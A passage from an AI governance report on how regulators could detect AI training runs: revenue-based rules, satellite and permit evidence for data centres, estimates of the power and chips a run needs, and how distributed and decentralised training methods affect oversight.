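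Rules can also be based on a company's size, as California's and New York's strictest duties already are in part through their revenue tests. If size alone triggered the duties, they could cover everything a company does, including post-training, heavy use of computation after training, and models it keeps for itself. Nobody would have to decide whether GLM-5.3 is a new model. Such rules would probably stay useful longer than a FLOP threshold, because the list of the richest AI developers changes less from year to year than the efficiency of their methods does.

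Company rules based on revenue would work best while only rich companies can train dangerous models, because a revenue test exempts the new firms and small groups that could train them as costs fall. A lower revenue limit would cover some of these developers, but also many businesses that have never trained a large model. Company rules are therefore a sensible way to supervise the frontier, but regulators would still have the problem of noticing small developers.

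## Which training sites can be seen from outside

Outsiders can use commercial satellite images and public records to find many of the world's largest AI data centres and estimate how much computing they contain. Small sites are much harder to find. Researchers have shown they can recognise data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts (MW), but a three-month training run at the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 5 MW. A regulator who relied on spotting data centres from outside could therefore already miss a run that the Act covers.

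### Finding a data centre

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute finds sites for its public survey of AI data centres. Its researchers usually start from a company announcement, a news report or someone else's database, and then look for the building in satellite images. When they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when a search for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio turned up sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

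Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment extends onto the roof or around the building, usually as rows of units with fans on top. Backup diesel generators stand in a line beside the building. A substation, where electricity arrives from the grid, is usually nearby.

Permits give some details that images can't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit for them. The permit documents list the number of generators and their capacity, and often the owner, the address and the number of planned buildings. Generator capacity is a rough guide to a site's peak power demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have backup power for much less than that.

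Power connections are another clue. Scher and colleagues note that the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need comparable amounts of power, are visible even in publicly available satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example from Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built its Colossus data centre. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation there. A second substation looked about the same size from above, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility's announcements supported that figure.

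Images also let outsiders check companies' claims. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. According to the Federation, an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. At Colossus, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when xAI's permits covered only 15, and the company removed the extra ones after public complaints.

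Analysts look for signs of heat to find out whether a finished site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones. At a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, it inferred from ordinary satellite images that the cooling towers were working, because the moving fans left coloured streaks and water vapour hung above some of the towers. Thermal satellites may make this easier. One launched in March 2026 can distinguish details 3.5 metres across, but the Federation leaves its use on data centres to future research.

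### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which estimates a unit's capacity from visible features such as the number and size of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

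facility power = IT power × peak PUE

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the power available to the computers and their network. The equipment overhead covers the other parts of the servers and the network. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

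At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each stand around the buildings. Epoch AI identifies these units as air-cooled chillers. It compared the power estimate from its cooling model with other evidence, including reports of the site's power capacity and an estimate based on the number of chips. Its six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

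At a PUE of 1.4, that leaves about 105 MW for the computers. Nvidia's GB200 chips are rated at about 1,200 watts each, or 2.1 kW with Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.74. If the computers use these chips, each building has room for about 50,000 of them, or 125,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists the whole site at 824 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents, which matches eight such buildings.

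Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For one Abilene building, that means between 75 and 147 MW. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of that figure, but they had adjusted the model using the same data, so it may be less accurate at new sites.

Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Even a correct cooling estimate can be a poor guide to IT power. For one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated 210 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit, but Epoch AI puts the IT power there at only about 79 MW per building.

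The type of chip can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site has 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, because Huawei's chips are much less efficient. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, against 0.8 at Abilene. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong chips could get the computing capacity wrong by a factor of 2.6. Epoch AI also had to rely on a report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the Horinger area were in use, which can't be observed from above.

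### The footprint of a training run

The same reasoning in reverse gives the size of the site that a training run needs:

chips = FLOP ÷ (seconds × utilisation × speed per chip)

power = chips × watts per chip, including cooling

An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. A 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 3,250 H100s. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server, so the run draws 4.2 MW, or about 5 MW with efficient cooling. Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a facility needs 2.5 times the rated power of its chips gives 5.7 MW.

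For runs of the same length, the power needed grows in proportion to the compute used. A 90-day run needs about 50 MW at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and 0.5 MW at the draft treaty's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP.

These amounts are small compared with those at the largest sites of 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists first the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It has 1,037 MW of IT power, more than the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power than New Carlisle but more computing capacity, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A training run using all of that capacity at 40 per cent utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over six hours.

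Newer chips reduce the footprint. At Abilene's 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 1,300 GB200 chips and, with cooling, roughly 3 MW. Better algorithms reduce it further. In the table below, the run always takes 90 days, chips become 30 per cent more energy-efficient each year, and the computation needed for a fixed ability falls either 1.6-fold or threefold a year.

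| Years from now | H100-equivalents, 1.6-fold | Power, 1.6-fold | H100-equivalents, threefold | Power, threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,250 | 3 MW | 3,250 | 3 MW |
| 1 | 2,030 | 1.4 MW | 1,080 | 0.8 MW |
| 2 | 1,270 | 0.7 MW | 360 | 0.2 MW |
| 3 | 790 | 0.3 MW | 120 | 0.05 MW |

### Where reliable detection ends

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The computers at such a site fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need a large cooling plant, which few ordinary buildings of that size have. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

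A 1 MW data centre's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW data centre has no distinctive features visible from outside.

Electricity records can also fail to identify a training site. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, so a steady load of 10 MW doesn't prove that a site is running AI. A 0.1 MW data centre is hard to pick out because it uses about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of those customers.

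The number of sites to check also rises quickly as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one open-source project that used a program to classify satellite images of buildings. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, but the largest of those four was only 3.2 MW. The method's real limit could therefore be anywhere between 3 and 10 MW. A run at the EU threshold, at 3 to 5 MW, falls at the lower end of that range. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. But the limit applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden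 sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious. Its report focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and the Federation doubts that analysts can find even these in satellite images without some idea of where to look. The two positions are compatible, since recognising a data centre in a picture is much easier than searching a country for one. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms, which could easily outnumber the real sites. Satellite images are therefore most useful for measuring a site somebody has already reported, or for choosing where to send an inspector.

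Finding a site also doesn't reveal whether a training run is happening there. The same chips can be used to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and these look alike from outside. Epoch AI often doesn't know which company is renting a site's computers, because the contracts are secret. A run of 10^25 FLOP inside Colossus 2 would be as hard to notice from a satellite as one in a small building, even though the location of Colossus 2 is public. But a regulator can at least ask the owner of a known site what the computers are being used for, and check the answer.

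### What public surveys cover

Public coverage has improved quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's survey included 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By 3 December 2026 the share had reached 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The survey's 96 sites have a combined facility power of 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

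The other half of the world's capacity may not be hard to find. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and its cooling model doesn't yet cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can each house tens of thousands of chips. But the institute acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in the news or in any database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of AI computing. The run in the worked example uses 5 MW, a twentieth of that 100 MW.

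Coverage is much weaker outside the United States. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to balance its survey, but Globaia's *The Build-out* counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 that Epoch AI had listed by September. Globaia attributes the low count to what open sources can verify, so it is a poor measure of how much computing China has. Many countries publish fewer permits than American local governments do, so analysts learn less about who owns a site and how large it is meant to be.

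Chinese sites that do appear in the survey can be hard to attribute. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 221 MW of IT power, far above any proposed detection limit, and says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. An international agreement would depend most on information from countries where public surveys are weakest, so governments couldn't rely on a public survey alone to check one another.

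### Larger frontier sites, smaller sites for old abilities

The sites where companies train frontier models are becoming easier to see. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 now has eleven times as many. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power has grown more slowly because chips have become more efficient. Together, the two rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the record sites rose by about 43 per cent a year.

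The power needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year by the gain in energy efficiency multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. At the rates in the table, it falls 2.1-fold to 3.9-fold a year, while the power of the largest site grows 2.3-fold. The ratio between the power needed for the newest ability and for any particular older one therefore grows roughly five- to nine-fold each year.

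The formula for how soon an ability slips under a training threshold also works for the limit of detection, once it includes the gain in energy efficiency:

years = ln(power needed today ÷ detection limit) ÷ ln(algorithmic gain × efficiency gain)

Suppose a company trains a model in 90 days at a site that draws 1,000 MW. With the faster algorithmic gain, another developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with less than 10 MW after about three and a half years. With the slower gain, this would become possible after a little over six years. In each case, it would take as long again for the power needed to fall from 10 MW to 0.1 MW, at which point the site would have no distinctive features visible from outside.

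These periods apply only to developers who train from random weights. The $600 example of further training on published weights takes about as much computation as one H100 performs in 12 days. Better satellite images will not make that visible. A developer could also spread a larger run over several sites, each with a smaller footprint.

Satellite surveillance can give governments early warning of new AI abilities, because they can see a record-breaking training site being built a year or more before it opens. They can use that time to ask its owner about safety. Surveillance gives much less warning when smaller developers become able to reproduce an existing dangerous ability.

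### The precedent of uranium enrichment

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar change. Natural uranium contains little of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so a country that wants a uranium bomb has to increase that isotope's share. Older plants did this by gaseous diffusion, which needed hundreds or thousands of large compressors and about 10,000 watts per square metre of plant. Centrifuges separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) estimate that a centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, comparable to an average food-service business.

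That is about a sixtieth as much. Infrared images can't pick out such a plant, and it leaks too little gas for sensors more than a few kilometres away to detect. Centrifuges have kept improving too, and Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* notes that more powerful machines would allow secret enrichment sites to be smaller. The power needed to train a model of fixed ability could fall sixtyfold in three to six years at the rates in the table.

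Iran worked on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years before a group outside government revealed the programme in 2002. Once international inspectors got into the plant at Natanz, they found traces of highly enriched uranium and evidence of undeclared experiments, which nobody could have detected from a distance.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains how nuclear inspectors work without a reliable remote signal. States declare what nuclear material they have and where they keep it, and inspectors check this on site. To find undeclared plants, inspectors depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. The early system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though outsiders discovered the weapons programmes, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. After Iraq came close to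 building one despite inspections, governments gave inspectors wider powers. Baker knows of no major failure where the strengthened system applies.

The comparison is only partly encouraging, because uranium is rare, radioactive and of little use to civilian businesses outside the nuclear industry, whereas companies all over the world buy AI chips for ordinary work. Still, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends a similar mixture of evidence: satellite and infrared images, news reports, social media posts and the records of companies that supply data centres with specialised parts. Inspectors would visit the sites that look suspicious.

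## Training one model across many smaller sites

The chips for one large training run have usually been close together, so analysts can measure the site using satellite images. Newer methods let a developer train one model across several distant sites over much slower connections.

In distributed training, a large company uses these methods to link its own data centres. In decentralised training, many independent parties use them to pool their computers over the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates often confuse the two, although they raise different problems for regulators.

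### Why the chips in one run sit together

To train a large model, developers make several copies of it and give each copy different text. They spread each copy over a group of chips because it doesn't fit into the memory of one. At every step, each group calculates a proposed change to the weights, called a gradient. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same result, so the copies stay identical.

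The gradients are about as large as the model, and the chips within a group exchange data even more often. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how engineers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second. A good home internet connection carries tens of megabytes a second, about a thousandth of the rate between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over home connections would take 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for gradients.

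In conventional training, also, no group of chips can start the next step until every group has finished the last, so one broken chip can stop thousands of others. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Technicians in a data centre can replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy of the model, but that doesn't work for a network of volunteers, where a computer may leave every few minutes.

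### How low-communication training works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It makes exchanges between sites rare. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps. The sites then combine their results:

change at one site = weights at the start − weights after H local steps

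shared change = average of the changes at all sites

new weights = weights at the start − outer step size × shared change

Every site adopts the new weights, and the cycle repeats. In practice the last line also includes momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier shared changes. The inventors found that this gave much better models than simply averaging the weights.

The saving is easy to calculate:

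share of time spent computing = computing time ÷ (computing time + waiting time)

In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a training step takes 4 seconds and exchanging results between sites over the internet takes 60. If the sites do this after every step, their chips compute for only 6 per cent of the time. Exchanging every 500 steps raises that to 97 per cent.

Developers can also shrink each exchange, for example by sending only the largest changes and rounding them to very few bits. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes in each. Each change used 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took up 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed at full 32-bit precision, a 146-fold reduction. Each computer kept a record of what it had left out and added it to the next round, so small changes that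 kept pointing the same way eventually grew large enough to send. The computers exchanged results only once every 30 steps, which brought the total reduction to more than 4,000-fold.

In Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, each site sends the model in fragments and keeps training while a fragment travels. The combined result arrives a few training steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short. Sending the model this way lowers both the peak load and the total load on the connection.

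The latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also no longer requires sites to train in lockstep. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that fails can rejoin later by copying the model's weights from another site.

All these versions require each site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. The company Pluralis Research avoids this by splitting the model into consecutive stages, so that each contributor holds only one. Contributors must constantly pass intermediate results from stage to stage, so Pluralis designed the model to make those results about 100 times smaller. Computers that hold the same stage average 5 per cent of their weights every 20 steps.

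### Runs over real distances

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect showed that the basic method works across continents by training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 groups of eight H100 chips took part. Each group trained separately for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then spent about eight minutes exchanging results with the others, so the chips were computing about 82 per cent of the time.

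INTELLECT-1 was a weak model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent, Lidin and colleagues found that it scored 33 per cent. Meta's Llama 2 7B, an older model trained with only about 1.4 times as much computation, scored 42 per cent. Another project, Psyche Consilience, trained a model of 40 billion parameters over the internet, and that model scored no better than chance.

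Covenant-72B did much better. The company Covenant AI and its collaborators trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula, or roughly a twentieth of the European Union's threshold. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s could apply to contribute. Each round used the work of at most 20 contributors, with an average of 17, and at least 70 took part at some point. Each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing about 94 per cent of the time, even though the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

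Covenant-72B scored 67 per cent on MMLU, slightly above Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense. These results are good evidence that training over the internet can produce a competent large model, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. Even at the lowest published estimate of algorithmic progress, 1.6× a year, a developer in early 2026 should have needed only about a third of Llama 2's computation to match it, and Covenant AI used more than half. The team's choice of data and methods might explain the extra computation just as well as training over the internet does.

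The newest of these runs, Pluralis-8B, was the hardest test of unreliable hardware. From 14 May to 23 June 2026, Avraham and colleagues trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 330 volunteers' computers, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and a smaller set of Pluralis's own machines. About 60 volunteers took part at any one time. Volunteers joined 669 times and left 607 times, and losing a large group around step 40,000 disrupted training only briefly. After adjusting for the rated speed of the chips, the network processed text 63 per cent as fast as a conventional H100 cluster.

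Pluralis-8B's error stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre. The reference run used the same compressed design, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable volunteers on error but not the effect of compression. The Pluralis-8B run was also small, with chips whose combined rated speed was about that of 40 H100s.

Google DeepMind has tested distributed training by a single owner. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. The groups ran about as fast as they would have in one building. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which data centres can largely get from existing internet links, and that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional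 training over the same connections.

The twentyfold figure overstates the method's advantage, because the team did not try to reserve more bandwidth for the conventional run, as any company planning a large run would. The team's paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". The more useful result is that distance hardly slowed the new method down.

| Run | Parameters | Training computation | Who supplied the chips |
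|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 contributors at a time, open to anyone |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | About 60 volunteers at a time, plus Pluralis |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | Not published | Google |

### Simulated results

The most striking figures for Decoupled DiLoCo come from simulations, including one of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that one failed roughly every half-minute. Conventional training that can continue with fewer chips did useful work 58 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for eight decoupled groups. The researchers also trained real models under this pattern of failures, using far fewer chips and reducing the data in each step to match the simulated loss of chips.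 A model with 5 billion parameters performed about as well as one trained conventionally.

The bandwidth figures are simulated too. In Google's announcement, conventional training across eight data centres needs 198 gigabits a second, and the new method needs 0.84. The lower figure depends on rounding each exchanged number to 4 bits. At 16 bits, the method needs 3.3 gigabits a second to keep the chips equally busy, still a sixtieth of what conventional training needs.

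For larger models, the only evidence comes from simulation. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 would need about 34 gigabits a second between sites to keep its chips busy 95 per cent of the time, if the sites exchanged results every 100 steps. Conventional training would need 324 gigabits a second. Nobody has published a low-communication run of that size.

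### How much computation the method wastes

When sites train copies of a model separately, the copies' weights diverge, and averaging them produces a slightly worse model than training together would. Charles and colleagues measured this loss in quality by training models of different sizes with one, two, four or eight separate copies that exchanged results every 30 steps. They compared the final error with that of conventional training on the same amount of text.

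| Parameters | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

The error grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. With two copies, the largest models did slightly better than conventionally trained ones, apparently because the outer step, with its momentum, is useful in itself.

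Small differences in error can correspond to large differences in computation. Epoch AI reads these results as a 1.5-fold loss of effective computation between one copy and eight, so that a developer with eight sites would need half as much computation again to get an equally good model. If each further eightfold increase in sites costs the same factor, then:

penalty for n sites = 1.5^(ln n ÷ ln 8)

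This implies that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of a conventional one, not counting any time the chips spend waiting.

Both numbers are rough. The scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted implies a penalty of only about 1.25 at eight copies for the model with 2.4 billion parameters, so 1.5 may be too high for large models. The figure for 10,000 sites is a much bolder extrapolation, since the measurements stop at eight copies. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested 16 and found slightly worse results, but they expect the gap to shrink with larger models and more data.

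Better methods may also shrink the penalty. *MuLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, replaces the optimiser, the rule each site uses to turn gradients into weight changes during its local steps. The new optimiser produces more consistent changes from site to site. It beat ordinary DiLoCo, especially with many sites, and stayed competitive with conventional training at 15 billion parameters. The penalty is probably small enough for a company to ignore with a handful of large sites, but nobody knows whether it is nearer to twofold or tenfold with thousands of small ones.

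### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

In reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training behind today's reasoning models, a model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts takes up most of the chips' time. A computer that does this only has to run the model, which takes less memory than training it, and send back text and scores. An attempt of several thousand tokens takes up tens of kilobytes, whereas the gradients of a large model take up many gigabytes.

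Only the computers that adjust the weights need fast connections to one another. The others need fresh copies of the model from time to time, but they can use a version two to five updates old, so they can keep working while a new copy downloads.

Prime Intellect used this division of labour for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 computers contributed to the further training of QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The computers writing attempts used four times as much computation as those updating the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they doubt that spreading the work was necessarily the cause. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

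Still, the technical argument is strong, and it applies to the stage of training that has lately produced some of the largest gains, as with GLM-5.3. If a growing share of a model's ability comes from this stage, developers will be able to spread a growing share of the work across sites without the penalties of doing the same with pre-training.

### Large companies linking large sites

Large companies want to link sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* looked at American gas power plants and found none with more than about 800 MW to spare. Requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over four and a half years to process. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for a single customer that might go bankrupt.

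Epoch AI tested whether distance would be an obstacle by working through a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. The run would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of new optical fibre. Epoch AI assumed conventional training, in which the sites exchange data after every step, because this is the hardest case.

Each training step would take about 5 seconds. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and with enough fibre the whole exchange between sites would take about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. The design requires 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the fibre and its equipment would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of the data centres.

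Companies have already taken smaller steps. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft says it wants to connect its Azure regions for large training runs. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies.

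Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one big campus as long as they can get enough power for it. Long links add points of failure, and building in several states requires several sets of permits. A single campus also keeps more options open, because it can run any training method that works over long distances, as well as future methods that might need too much communication to be split across distant sites.

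Anyone with satellite images could find all 23 sites in Epoch AI's example. The smallest draws 300 MW, about thirty times the level at which researchers can reliably recognise a data centre. It would be harder to tell that the sites were being used to train the same model, and a cluster threshold that counts only the machines in one building would understate the computing power their owner could use for a single training run.

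### How far volunteer networks can grow

Decentralised projects have to find chips before they can spread a training run across them. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest of these projects had used about a thousandth of the computation of the biggest frontier runs. The computation used by decentralised projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. If both rates continued, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

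Epoch AI is skeptical of volunteer networks for AI training, and uses earlier ones to estimate how large such a network might become. Folding@home, a volunteer protein-simulation project, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. A network running at that speed for 100 days could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the run that produced GPT-4. This estimate is generous because it assumes that AI training would use the volunteers' chips as efficiently as protein simulation did. If training were six times less efficient, the run would equal only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of conventional training.

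A comparison with Bitcoin gives a higher figure. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth roughly $30 billion, and the same money would pay for a gigawatt of AI chips and a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But miners invest because the network pays them, and a decentralised AI project would have to offer a comparable return. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading start-ups in the field had raised a total of about $145 million.

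From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025 and keep growing rapidly for another three to six years. The second estimate doesn't follow from the first, because runs growing 20-fold a year would become 50 times larger in 16 months and 5,000 times larger in less than three years. Growth would either stop sooner than Epoch AI suggests or slow down well before then.

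The runs reported in 2026 suggest that this growth is already slowing. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, whose results came out 15 months earlier. At a growth rate of 20-fold a year, it would have used about 40 times as much. Pluralis-8B used less than either. Covenant-72B still used only about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4, a model from 2025, so volunteer projects have probably fallen further behind the largest training runs since Epoch AI made its comparison. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, and a single well-funded project could change it.

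Pluralis also published rare data on how many people want to join. Over about five weeks, 612 different clients asked to take part and 208 got in. The company rejected the others mostly because it had capped the number of places, so it could have run a larger network. Still, a few hundred applicants is far short of the roughly 280,000 graphics processors that Folding@home drew on.

Researchers disagree about how large a model the technology would allow. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. In a later, more optimistic study, Epoch AI argued that developers have yet to combine many of the known ways to save bandwidth, and could train much larger models if they did. The results from Covenant-72B support the later view, at least up to 72 billion parameters.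 The shortage of chips looks like a harder limit than the network.

Decentralised runs can matter without reaching the frontier, because cheaper chips and better methods help them too. They could become an important source of open-weight models if the companies that now publish their weights stop. Supporters also see them as a counterweight to a few powerful companies, and as a way to train on private data without it leaving its owner's computer.

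### What spreading a run means for oversight

Kryś and colleagues expect a training run spread across many sites to be harder for regulators to detect than one in a single large data centre. There may also be no single point at which anyone can stop it. In a true peer-to-peer network, computers would find one another, check one another's work and replace any that dropped out, so a government could seize some of the machines without ending the run.

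No large run of this kind has yet worked without some central control. Prime Intellect approved the contributors to INTELLECT-1 in advance. Anyone could offer to help train Covenant-72B, but a validator program selected whose work counted in each round, and all the exchanges went through one company's storage service, Cloudflare's. Pluralis controlled which volunteers could join its run and could revoke their access. It also kept the first and last stages of the model on its own machines, and training could not continue without them. In each case, a government could probably have halted the run by giving orders to one or two companies.

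Halting a run also achieves less if somebody else can resume it. Covenant AI has published copies of the weights from different points in training, and anyone with enough chips could resume training from one of them. Pluralis, by contrast, aims to build a network in which no participant ever holds the whole model. That would make the model harder to copy, but also harder for a regulator to obtain and test. For now, Pluralis itself has machines in every stage and stores the saved copies.

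Heim and Pilz think the fears about oversight are overstated. They told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre computing power to train a frontier model, even by combining several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing. Heim and Pilz add that each site would still be too big to keep secret, and that connecting small sites would take huge amounts of fibre, which would require visible construction work.

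Later evidence has weakened the point about fibre. Google's run over four regions used ordinary connections between data centres, and Covenant-72B used the public internet. Those models were far smaller than frontier ones, but the simulations suggest that larger models would also need much less bandwidth than Heim and Pilz assumed. Transformer itself warns that reinforcement learning could remove the need for both large facilities and new fibre.

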